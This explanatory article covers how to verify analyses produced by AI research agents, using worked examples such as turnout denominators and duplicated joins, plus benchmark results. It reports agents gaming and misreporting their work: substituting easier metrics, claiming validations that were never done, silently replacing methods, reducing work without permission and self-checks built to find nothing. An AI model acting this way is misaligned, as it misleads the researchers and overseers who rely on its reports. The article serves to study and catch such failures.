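# Checking the substance of analyses produced by AI research agents

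## What does it mean to check the substance of an AI-made analysis?

An AI research agent is a language model that plans an investigation, reads sources, writes and runs code, and writes up the results, over many steps and with little human input. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts a system as an agent if it chooses its next action within at least one stage of the research, rather than needing a new prompt from a person for every step. Some agents handle a single stage, such as data analysis, while others go from an idea to a finished manuscript.

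An AI research agent usually gives the user a folder of files. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes agents that had to design and carry out their own test of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each run produced a research plan, an analysis script, a table of estimated effects and a written conclusion. Other agents add cleaned datasets, figures and logs (the record of commands and their output).

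Checking the substance of an AI-made analysis means finding out whether it answers the question somebody asked and whether its numbers come from the work it describes. Checking its form is a much smaller job, which involves confirming that the files are there, the code runs, the tests pass, and the values lie in a plausible range. A short script can do all of this in seconds, but an analysis can pass every one of these checks and still give a wrong answer.

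### Four questions about one analysis

Suppose a state starts registering residents to vote automatically, for instance when they apply for a driving licence, and an official asks an agent whether the policy raised turnout. The agent downloads election data, writes a script and delivers a five-page report in which it concludes that turnout fell. Before the official acts on that conclusion, somebody has to answer four separate questions.

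To check whether the code runs, a reviewer executes the script and looks at whether it finishes and whether turnout comes out between 0 and 100%. Running the same code on the same data again is a rerun. This corresponds to computational reproducibility, which *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) defines as getting a study's findings again from the original data and code. A rerun can expose a missing file or a result that changes from one execution to the next, but it will repeat any mistakes in the script.

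Checking the substance of an analysis includes checking that the report matches what the agent ran. For example, an agent might fit six models, describe the one that adjusts for age and income, and take the headline figure from another that adjusts for nothing. A reviewer could find no fault in the code or the text and still miss that they are about different models. To settle this, a reviewer needs provenance, the recorded path from a reported number back to the run, data and code that produced it. Someone also has to compare the report with that record because, as Ding and colleagues point out, software that logs the settings and results of every run will not by itself reveal that a write-up departs from the log.

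One part of checking an analysis is checking that it measures the intended quantity. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand and define it separately from the method used to estimate it. "Turnout" alone is not an estimand because it doesn't specify a denominator. *Voter turnout*, an MIT Election Lab explainer on how researchers measure participation, lists several possible denominators, and its figures for the 2020 presidential election show how much the choice matters. About 159.7 million people voted, which is 62.0% of the 257.6 million residents of voting age, or 66.7% of the 239.4 million people eligible to vote.

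Suppose the agent divided by registered voters instead, as states and news outlets often do. That is a bad choice for this policy, because automatic registration is meant to increase the number of registered voters, which is the denominator. FairVote's explainer *Voter Turnout* describes how more people may vote while the percentage of registered voters who turn out goes down. Some invented figures illustrate the effect.

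| | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible residents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Registered voters | 700,000 | 900,000 |
| Votes cast | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Turnout among registered voters | 80% | 70% |
| Turnout among eligible residents | 56% | 63% |

All four percentages are correct. The official wanted to know whether a larger share of eligible voters had voted. That share rose by seven points, but the agent reported a ten-point fall.

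This is a semantic error: the code runs and the output looks plausible, but it does not measure or show what the report states. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, use the term "silent errors" for much the same thing. They note that to turn a question into code, an agent has to choose which source to use, what scope to cover, what each data field means and which statistical definition to apply, and a wrong choice may not stop the code. In one of their examples, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without a rule for pairing the rows, so the code ran without crashing but matched every entry in one list with every entry in the other, giving a well-formed table of 25 rows. Crashes seem to be the lesser problem in other fields too. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reuse neuroscience datasets, failures were rarely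 simple execution errors.

After fixing the estimand, analysts must still choose which elections and which other states to compare, and what adjustments to make. They must also decide how to count voters, because seven states did not record how many people turned out in 2020. In such cases, analysts have traditionally used the number of votes in the race that drew the most. A specification is one complete set of these choices, covering data, exclusions, variables, model and standard errors. Two competent analysts can agree on the estimand and still choose different specifications.

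Checking the substance also means checking whether the conclusion follows from the figures. Suppose the agent corrects the denominator and now reports that the policy raised turnout from 56% to 63%. Both figures are right, but they don't show that the policy caused the increase. If the earlier election was a midterm and the later one presidential, turnout would probably have gone up anyway, since presidential elections draw more voters. A comparison with states that kept the old rules would help account for this, though states that adopt a reform may already differ from the rest. The same problem arises with a related reform, Election Day registration, which lets people register and vote on the same day. States that have it tend to have higher turnout, but MIT Election Lab reports that researchers disagree about whether the reform causes this or high-turnout states are more likely to pass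 it. The lab suspects that both are partly true.

The two faults are worth keeping apart because a reviewer finds them in different places. Reading the code can reveal the wrong denominator, but the reviewer has to read the report itself to find the unsupported "raised", since the code behind that sentence may be faultless. A strict statistician might fairly object that the official wanted a causal effect all along, so a bad comparison is another way of missing the estimand.

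Quick checks show only whether the code ran. A range check would pass either 70% or 63%. A unit test, a small program that confirms that code does what its writer intended, would also pass if the writer intended to divide by registered voters, because the script does that.

### The missing answer key

A test that fails whenever the answer is wrong would be better, but it is often unavailable, for reasons the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker explained in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. Software testers use the word oracle for any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, and much of testing theory assumed that the tester has one. Weyuker observed that for many programs the tester has none, or could get one only with impractical effort. One obvious case, she noted, is a program written to find out an answer, since nobody would have needed the program if the answer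 had been available. This is called the test oracle problem, and nearly every piece of original research has it, including the analysis of turnout, because the official who asked for it did not know the answer.

The difficulty of checking an analysis is easy to overlook because coding agents have made much of their progress on tasks with an oracle, meaning a way to test whether the output is correct. Ding and colleagues contrast software repair with reproducing a published result. When an agent repairs a software fault, benchmark designers can score the repair in a fixed software environment with hidden tests that people wrote beforehand, and those tests reject many repairs that merely look right. When an agent tries to reproduce a published result, it has only a number in a table to compare with its own. An accuracy of 0.91 is correct only for a particular data split, random seed, method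 of preparing the inputs and definition of the metric, and the paper may omit some of these. A wrong reimplementation may also happen to produce a number near 0.91, and nothing in the paper would rule it out. A new analysis is even harder to check because there is no published number to compare it with.

In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can determine whether a proof is valid by mechanically checking every step, whether a person or a model wrote it. Formal mathematics is an exception, because no such program exists for checking a claim about, for example, the effect of a registration law.

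An analysis needs checking even when its answer is known to be right. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) notes that in current benchmarks for data-analysis agents, a correct final answer does not always reflect the intended analysis. In the turnout case, an agent could correctly report that the policy raised turnout but base this on a comparison of a midterm with a presidential year, which would not show that the policy had any effect. The next official to use the same script on another state would have no protection against a wrong answer.

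Weyuker's 1982 paper suggests, among other remedies, running the program on simple inputs whose answers a person can work out by hand, and comparing its outputs with those of a second program written independently for the same job. The research equivalent of the second program is an independent rebuild, in which an analyst writes the analysis again from the question, the methods text or the raw sources, without the original code. A rebuild can catch errors that a rerun would repeat, but this depends largely on where the analyst starts. An analyst who starts from the official's question might correctly divide by eligible residents, while one who starts from a methods section containing the words "turnout among registered voters" will repeat the mistake of dividing by registered voters. Agreement between two analyses, or between two programs, is therefore evidence of correctness only to the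 extent that their writers did not share the same wrong idea.

### Scoring a reviewer

The lack of an answer key also makes it hard to say how good any method of checking is. If a reviewer reports three mistakes in the turnout analysis, nobody can say whether that is all of them or a tenth of them. Researchers get around this by planting errors in an analysis and measuring how many of them a reviewer finds.

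Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer identifies errors. Recall is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's reported errors that are real. Suppose a researcher plants ten errors in an otherwise sound script, and the reviewer reports eight problems, of which six are planted errors and two are false alarms. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

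A reviewer can easily raise either precision or recall at the expense of the other. Flagging all 200 lines gives a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%, and doesn't help anyone find the errors. Reporting only the most blatant mistake gives a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%. Which matters more depends on who has to deal with the output. Low precision wastes the time of whoever follows up the reports, while low recall leaves errors in a document that people now believe somebody has checked.

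Planting errors does not fully restore the answer key, because real analyses usually contain other errors too. If a reviewer flags one of these, it will look like a false alarm until a person examines it. And a reviewer who is good at finding the errors researchers think of planting may be worse at finding the ones agents make.

### Why checking has become the constraint

Agents have made analyses easy to produce, but checking them has not become easier at the same rate. The broadest evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend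 more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For a scientist who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters.

About 44% of the scientists surveyed also said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These figures are weaker evidence about checking analyses than they look, because "downstream" includes laboratory work and data collection. A biologist waiting for laboratory space has a different problem from an official who doubts a report. What scientists mean by checking also varies. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu described a "verification tax" that involves reading code in computer science and running laboratory tests in the health sciences. All the survey's figures are the scientists' own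 estimates, and because the researchers recruited participants through online panels, frequent users of AI may be over-represented.

*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one request in three, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. They may also have checked other outputs outside the chat, since a scientist can open the data in another window. Still, people do seem to check selectively, focusing on where they think the difficulty lies, so they could easily miss a wrong denominator in a routine-looking division.

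Checking an analysis also requires the materials behind it. Ding and colleagues call the shortage of these materials the verification gap, and measured it by reviewing the papers and public materials for 24 systems, most of them built for AI research. Twenty of the 24 (83%) released their code. Only nine (38%) released random seeds, the numbers that make a program's random draws repeatable, or execution traces, the step-by-step logs of a run. One person did the main classification, but a second person who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed on released materials 90% of the time, so the difference between the two rates is probably real. The figures may overstate how much can be checked, because nobody tested whether the released code still runs. Even if it does, an outsider who gets a different number from the published one cannot tell, without the seeds and traces, whether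 the difference is due to chance or whether the published number came from some other run or no run at all.

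## Which errors survive when the files are present and the tests pass?

Silent errors often reach the user even when an agent checks its own work. Yan and colleagues ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: KramaBench (questions whose answers are scattered across large collections of files), DA-Code (data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis) and DABStep (multi-step questions about financial data). DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no failure.

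Even with iterative verification, 38% of all tasks ended in a silent error. The real share could be higher, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero, and partly correct answers can also contain semantic errors. Switching DS-STAR from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna raised its KramaBench score only from 48.4% to 53.0%, so a different model may not help much.

### Defining the variables

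*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of automated decision-makers in a game and a conveyor simulator, includes an example of a wrong definition. AI agents wrote the project's analysis scripts. One statistic, which measured agreement between decisions, at first wrongly included decisions taken without ammunition. A range check would not have caught the error, because an agreement rate lies between 0 and 100% whichever decisions it includes.

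The project's fixed checks caught the error. The researchers preregistered every experiment and ran each analysis script on positive and negative controls (inputs where the effect is known to be present or absent) before running it on the results. They also had a program compare every reported number with the logged data. That comparison would probably have missed this error, since the script did produce the number from the logs.

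A reviewer without such controls can write the definition in words, including who is excluded, then classify a few raw records by hand and compare the results with the code's output. This works for treatments as well as outcomes, for instance when an agent must decide which counties count as having adopted voting by mail.

### Joining the tables

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of 1,000 discharged patients were later readmitted. The patient table has one row per patient and shows 130 readmissions, or 13.0%. The agent joins this table to a table of visits by patient number to find which ward each patient stayed on. But 100 patients have two rows in the visits table. A join returns one row for every match, so each of those patients now appears twice, including 40 who were readmitted.

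| | Patients | Readmitted patients | Rows after the join | Rows marked as readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visit row | 900 | 90 | 900 | 90 |
| Two visit rows | 100 | 40 | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 1,100 | 170 |
| Readmission rate | | 13.0% | | 15.5% |

The code runs, nothing is missing, and 15.5% is a believable readmission rate. A unit test that checks whether each row has the right ward for its patient would pass, because every row is correct. The rate rises because the duplicated patients, who now count twice, have a readmission rate of 40%, against 10% for everyone else. If both groups had a rate of 13%, the overall rate would not have changed, but the analysis would still have counted 1,100 observations and understated its uncertainty.

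Comparing the row count with the patient count exposes the fault, because there are 1,100 rows but only 1,000 patients. Counting distinct patient numbers also helps, because if the same join had dropped 100 patients who had no visit row, the total would be back at 1,000 and the row count would look fine. To repair the join, somebody has to decide which visit matters. Telling the software to delete duplicates may just keep whichever row comes first.

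Joins can also lose data without raising an error. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that lost an entire year of data by using an inner join, which keeps only the entries found in both tables.

They built a system called RADAR to catch such faults while the agent is still working. The agent submits each operation in a structured form that names its inputs, and RADAR compares the operation with what it has already observed in the data. For example, if a complete list of the values in a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the real values. If it has only a preview of the column, it allows the filter, because the value may appear further down. RADAR also rejects a merge that has no rule for pairing rows, the fault behind the 25-row table of rankings. When a join runs but returns no rows, RADAR adds a diagnosis and leaves the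 decision to the agent, since an empty result is sometimes right.

Yan and colleagues also ran RADAR with these checks switched off. All three columns below use the same model.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR without runtime checks | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench score | 48.4% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| DA-Code score | 46.4% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| DABStep score | 32.9% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 377 | 289 |

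Comparing the last two columns is the fairer test of the checks, because RADAR also differs from DS-STAR in how it finds and reads its sources. The checks cut silent errors by 88, or nearly a quarter. But full RADAR did worse than DS-STAR on the easy DABStep tasks, with 80.6% correct against 86.1%.

Transformation errors, the category that includes bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR. Errors of scope or selection fell only slightly, from 17.6% to 15.6%. This is roughly what one would expect, because software can detect a merge that has no pairing rule, but the tables may contain nothing to show that an agent analysed the wrong years. The hospital's join would also pass the merge rule, because it names a key. RADAR records the row count after each query, so the log would show 1,100, but somebody would still have to compare it with 1,000.

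### Choosing the unit of analysis

An agent can analyse the wrong unit even when the table is correct. Say a hospital tries a new discharge routine on ten wards and keeps the old one on ten others, with 50 patients on each ward. An agent could easily run a regression that treats the file's 1,000 rows as independent observations. But the hospital assigned the routine to wards, and patients on the same ward share staff and often have similar illnesses.

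Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. If it is 0.05 here, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45 times what the regression assumes, a factor known as the design effect. The 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the standard error should be 1.86 times as large. An effect that seemed to be 2.5 standard errors from zero is only about 1.3 away, which is weak evidence.

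Quick checks don't help here because the estimated effect may be right and only the stated uncertainty wrong. A reviewer can find the error by checking the level at which treatment was assigned and comparing the number of units at that level, 20 in this case, with the reported sample size. Repeating the regression on ward averages, or with standard errors that allow for the grouping, shows how much the error matters.

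### Leakage, metrics and the choice of results

Agents that do machine learning research can make mistakes in how they test a model. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled tests for four such mistakes: choosing favourable benchmarks, data leakage, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research task and produce a finished paper. To keep the systems from relying on remembered answers, the researchers invented a task in which a model must accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule.

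Leakage happens when a model gets information it would not have in real use, such as the answers in the test data. Simple checks miss it because it looks like a good result. To detect it, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the model had seen the test labels.

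The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of 20 runs and scored 100% in three of those five. Agent Laboratory exceeded it once in 20 runs, by a single point. The researchers found that the systems had sometimes used only part of the supplied data or made up their own dataset, and had not always disclosed this in their papers. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. According to the logs of one Agent Laboratory run, the system used invented data to speed up training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, below its ceiling of 70%, so the score alone would not have revealed this. Reading the code that loads and splits the data would reveal it, as would checking that the evaluation covered all 10,000 test examples.

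To test whether the systems would report only the higher of two accuracy scores, the researchers gave them two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colours. The researchers then corrupted the test labels so that one measure would come out lower.

Agent Laboratory's choice of measure mostly followed the order of the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it used only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where the corruption had made its results look worse than the colour measure's. When the colour measure came first, it used both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used neither in 16 of its 40 runs, instead reporting metrics such as training loss or a measure it had invented. The reader gets the wrong metric, but this looks more like carelessness than cheating.

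*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation on 100 research tasks, reports less innocent errors. In 68.1% of the analyses, agents replaced the required metric with one they could hit. The tasks were open-ended and nothing outside the agent checked its methods, which may explain some of the difference. A script that looks for a number in a results file will accept any of these substitutes. A reviewer can catch them by taking the metric from the original question before reading the report, then computing it from the saved predictions.

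The agents' choice of benchmarks also depended on superficial cues. Luo and colleagues gave agents 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across difficulty levels until the researchers showed it the best existing score on each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest group then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. The scores on easy datasets may all be correct, in which case a rerun would confirm them. Running the method on some of the datasets the agent passed over would show whether the result holds more widely.

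To test for selection after the fact, the researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their results on the training and validation data, which researchers may properly use to choose between models. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the lowest-ranked candidate in 200 trials with the original scores, but picked it 49.0% of the time with the scores reversed. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1.0% to 10.0%. Because the winning experiment is real and its numbers reproduce, a reviewer can learn that it was the best of many runs only by seeing a record of the others.

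Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. For each pitfall, they gave a language model 200 projects, half of which contained it. They had planted the pitfall in some of these projects themselves. Working from the finished paper alone, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time and found 78.3% of the pitfalls, but it also flagged 30.0% of the projects without the pitfall. At those rates, if only one project in ten had a given pitfall, fewer than a quarter of the model's flags would be right. The systems and the reviewing model date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but any reviewer working from the paper alone will have little evidence if it leaves out four of its five experiments.

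### Replacing the planned method

Sometimes the paper describes a sound method that the agent never ran. Usually the agent starts with the right plan, but then a download fails or the computer runs out of memory, and the quickest way to get the script to finish is to use an easier method. If the agent later writes the paper from its plan, the paper won't mention the change.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, call this "implementation drift under execution pressure". Three of their four attempts to produce machine learning papers with a chain of six agents failed during implementation or evaluation. They also report that agents leaned towards defaults from their training data, lost track of context over long tasks, and declared success despite obvious failures, all of which would make the drift worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports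 a similar loss of context. Its agents could no longer use some of their instructions effectively after compaction, in which software condenses a long working history to fit within the model's limits.

Four attempts are too few to show how common the drift is. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 runs in which agents tried to reproduce published machine learning research. They report that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 (43%) were free of shortcuts. The most common fault was stopping early while claiming a full validation, which happened in 16 runs. One of these runs tested only one of the three required configurations. In six runs the agent weakened the experimental set-up without saying so, and in five it replaced the core method. Some runs had more than one fault.

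An agent can get the expected metrics without reproducing the method. One agent was reproducing a system that retrieves documents and then uses a language model to write an answer from them. The component that writes the answer failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a simple lookup for exactly matching text and matched the expected metrics without training anything. In another run, an agent could not download the pretrained version of PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, so it trained one from scratch. That made the planned comparison meaningless, though the program still produced its scores.

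Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by writing a contract before the run that lists the required components, data and metrics. Their software then checks whether the new method beats the baseline as it did in the original paper, with a similar score. It also parses the code for the required components, and compares the code and logs with the contract to see whether the agent changed the experiment. Removing the score comparison lowered the average score of 44.2 by only 0.7 points, while removing the contract comparison lowered it by 5.5.

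That fits the case of the text lookup, where the scores matched but the method was missing. But the points come from an overall quality score, which also depends on things like whether the code crashes, so they don't measure what share of replaced methods each check finds. A "clean" run is only one that passed the researchers' own three checks, so there may be unnoticed replacements among the 13. For a single analysis, a reviewer can do much the same by hand by listing the steps in the methods section and finding the line of code and the log entry for each.

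### Drawing the conclusion

An agent can run the right method and report the right numbers but still conclude too much, and checking the numbers won't catch this error. In four of the runs that Yu and colleagues examined, the experiment was so small that it reversed the original finding. U-Net, a neural network for outlining objects in images, performed worse than simpler networks when the agent ran it at small scale. That result is valid for small experiments, but it doesn't show that the original paper was wrong.

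Agents also protect conclusions they should test. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, 69.0% of analyses included a validation that could not fail, and 44.6% set an unreachable condition for disproving the hypothesis. In 39.2%, the agent reasoned backward from its intended conclusion. The agents often judged correctly that something was wrong, for example with a baseline, but continued anyway. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites further work suggesting that research agents may defend explanations that their own data contradict, though the paper is mainly about misattributed numbers (real values reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run).

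One way to catch this is to write down what result would have counted against the conclusion, then check whether the analysis could have produced it. Another is to have someone write a conclusion from the results table alone. If theirs is much weaker than the agent's, the agent's conclusion needs more support.

### Carrying an early error forward

A small error at one step can determine everything after it. The drug-industry news story *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) opens with a chemistry agent checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile system. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the full record of a similar case from an agent built on GPT-4o.

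The agent had a tool for predicting the side effects of a molecule written in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. It chose the right tool but typed the label "SMILES:" in front of the molecule, and the tool returned an invalid-SMILES error. The agent assumed the molecule was the problem. It tried to clean up the notation with a second tool, but left the label in and failed again.

The agent then asked a general-purpose AI tool the question, describing the molecule only as a compound with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". The tool replied with a long, cautious discussion of what such compounds might do and recommended monitoring the liver. The agent concluded from this that side effects were likely and answered "Yes", but the correct answer was "No".

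The error was visible at first because it produced an error message. It became a silent error when the agent replaced a prediction about one molecule with general remarks about a class of compounds, since a user who saw only the final "Yes" would not know about the substitution. If a chemist then dropped the molecule or ordered liver tests, those decisions would also rest on the unsupported answer.

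Such slips were rare in the specialised chemistry tasks, where over 99% of the agent's 102 errors came from faulty tools. A reviewer could have found this one by searching the log for failed calls and checking what the agent did next. The obvious repair would be to remove the label and rerun the predictor, but the new answer could still be wrong, because the agent got only 70% of the benchmark's side-effect questions right even with its tools.

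## How often do agents misreport their own work, and do they notice?

When AI research agents write whole papers, most of the papers contain at least one statement that the agent's own code and logs contradict or fail to support. The largest count comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote 15 papers. Of those 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. Eleven of the 15 papers by GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, passed, while six of the nine agents had none that passed.

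### Fifteen open problems

The problems came from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. For each of 15 papers, one of its authors proposed a follow-up that, as far as that author knew, nobody had published. One follow-up was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. Another was to find a faster way to choose measurements in automated experiments.

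The scientists also stated what a follow-up would have to show to succeed, and these conditions are used for grading because there is no answer key. Nobody knows the right noise limit, but a grader can check whether it was measured as the scientist required and whether the figure in the paper matches the logs. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, drafted the task descriptions and grading rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

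Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, along with a task description that disclosed all the conditions, including rules of conduct such as the requirement that every number in the paper trace to a log entry. The agent had to submit a paper, the code behind it and the logs. It had internet access, plenty of computing power and no time limit. Whenever an agent ended its session, the researchers relaunched it to review its own work, up to five times or until it judged the work complete. The failing papers were therefore not cut short by a deadline.

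GPT-6-Astra also served as the judge. It graded every paper four times, and an item passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into overlapping categories:

| Integrity failure | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
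| Agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the baseline method | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

The last row suggests that agents rarely write made-up results directly into the code. An integrity item can also fail because the evidence for a claim is missing, so we can't tell from the total of 114 how many of the unsupported numbers the agents invented.

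The papers did even worse on the other two tests. Only one of the 135 came with everything the task required, and 128 lacked some of the files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation or a training log for each random seed. No paper met all of the scientist's conditions for success.

### One failed item fails the paper

One failed item fails the whole integrity check, so the figure of 114 does not show how much of each paper was wrong. The share of items passed gives a better idea.

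| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing at least 90% of integrity items | Papers passing all integrity items | Scientist's items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7% | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 60.2% |
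| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 66.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 44.3% |

Even good agents often fail under the strict rule. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and an agent passes each one 97.8% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass all 20 on only 64% of papers, and an agent that passes each item 90% of the time would do so on only 12%.

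The six agents that scored zero wrote 90 papers between them, and none passed even 90% of its integrity items. Typically a third or more of the items failed, so strictness doesn't explain the zeros.

Agents also varied so much that the overall failure rate of 84% is a poor guide to any one of them. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the integrity items, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 90.4%. The two most common faults overall were papers that didn't match their code and numbers that contradicted the evidence, and none of GPT-6-Astra's papers had either.

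However, GPT-6-Astra was grading its own papers, which is a reason for caution about its lead. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the opinions of the original scientists, and the two agreed in all 41 cases on whether a paper had met the scientist's goal. They also asked the scientists about weaknesses and scientific quality, but not about whether the numbers matched the logs, so the integrity verdicts have less human backing than the others.

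### Counting statements instead of papers

An agent can look much more reliable when researchers grade single statements. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) evaluated an agent of the same name from Edison Scientific, a company where several of them work. The agent takes a dataset and a research goal, spends up to 12 hours analysing data and searching the literature, and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication.

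The researchers took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers cited in the reports, and had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They marked 79.4% of the statements as supported. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for claims about the literature, and 57.9% for synthesis, meaning statements that interpret the results.

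Those percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for that category could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. A lower rate for synthesis is still believable, because the evaluators noted that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims. Mitchener and colleagues also suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A reviewer with limited time should probably start with the sentences that interpret the results.

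Much of the gap between Kosmos's 79.4% accuracy and the 114 failures in 135 papers comes from counting individual claims in one case and whole papers in the other. Kosmos reports present their findings as "discovery narratives" of about 25 claims each. At 79.4% accuracy, around five of those claims would be wrong. If errors were independent, only about one narrative in 300 would have none, so Kosmos would nearly always fail under a rule that rejects a narrative for one false claim.

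The Kosmos experts judged whether each statement was true, not whether the agent had reported its work accurately. An agent can make a true statement without having run the analysis it describes, or describe its work faithfully and still be wrong about biology. The 79.4% is therefore not a rate of honest reporting, and finding that rate would require comparing each statement with the cited code.

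### What agents miss in their own work

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 randomly chosen runs to find out why the papers fell short. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. It took a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, the agent recognised it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or accepted a weaker result instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the required work without permission.

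The 64 runs came from a pool of 105, the number produced by seven agents, so it is unclear how many involved GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers seem to have added later. The figure of 58 may make those two look worse than they are.

One of the 64 cases shows how an agent can check its work in a way that is certain to find nothing. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (a kind of mathematical function) at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. But the launcher it wrote, the script that starts the experiments, listed the families only at setting 7, so the four runs at setting 6 never started.

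The agent then wrote a second script to check that every experiment had finished. This script took its list of experiments from the launcher, and that list omitted the four missing runs. The script found results for all 41 listed experiments and reported "41/41" with no missing outputs. In later reviews, the agent kept relying on the script and never compared its list with the plan.

A checker that took its list of runs from the original plan would have reported four missing. A person can do the same check without reading any code, by listing the requested experiments and counting them in the logs. The list has to come from the request, because one that the agent produced along the way may already omit some experiments.

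Other agents saw a warning and explained it away. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a test to confirm that two versions of a formula gave the same values. It set the largest acceptable difference at 0.0001, but the actual difference was 0.0001185, and the test printed "FAIL". The agent attributed the difference to rounding in the output file. It may well have been right, but it declared the formula validated without running a new test.

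An agent's corrections to its own work need checking too. Claude Opus 5 found a mistake in how it had calculated the bias of a measurement and corrected it in one part of its analysis. It then said the figure was correct, but the code that drew the figure still used the old calculation.

Agents do catch some serious errors. Claude Fable 5 reported that its method ran 1.6 times as fast as the standard one, but later recorded that it had timed its method on eight processor threads and the standard one on a single thread. When it ran both on one thread, the advantage shrank to about 8%. In another run, Claude Opus 5 noticed that it had promised a benefit in its paper's introduction and denied it in the results section. The paper had passed its automated checks because every number was traceable and the contradiction was between two passages of prose.

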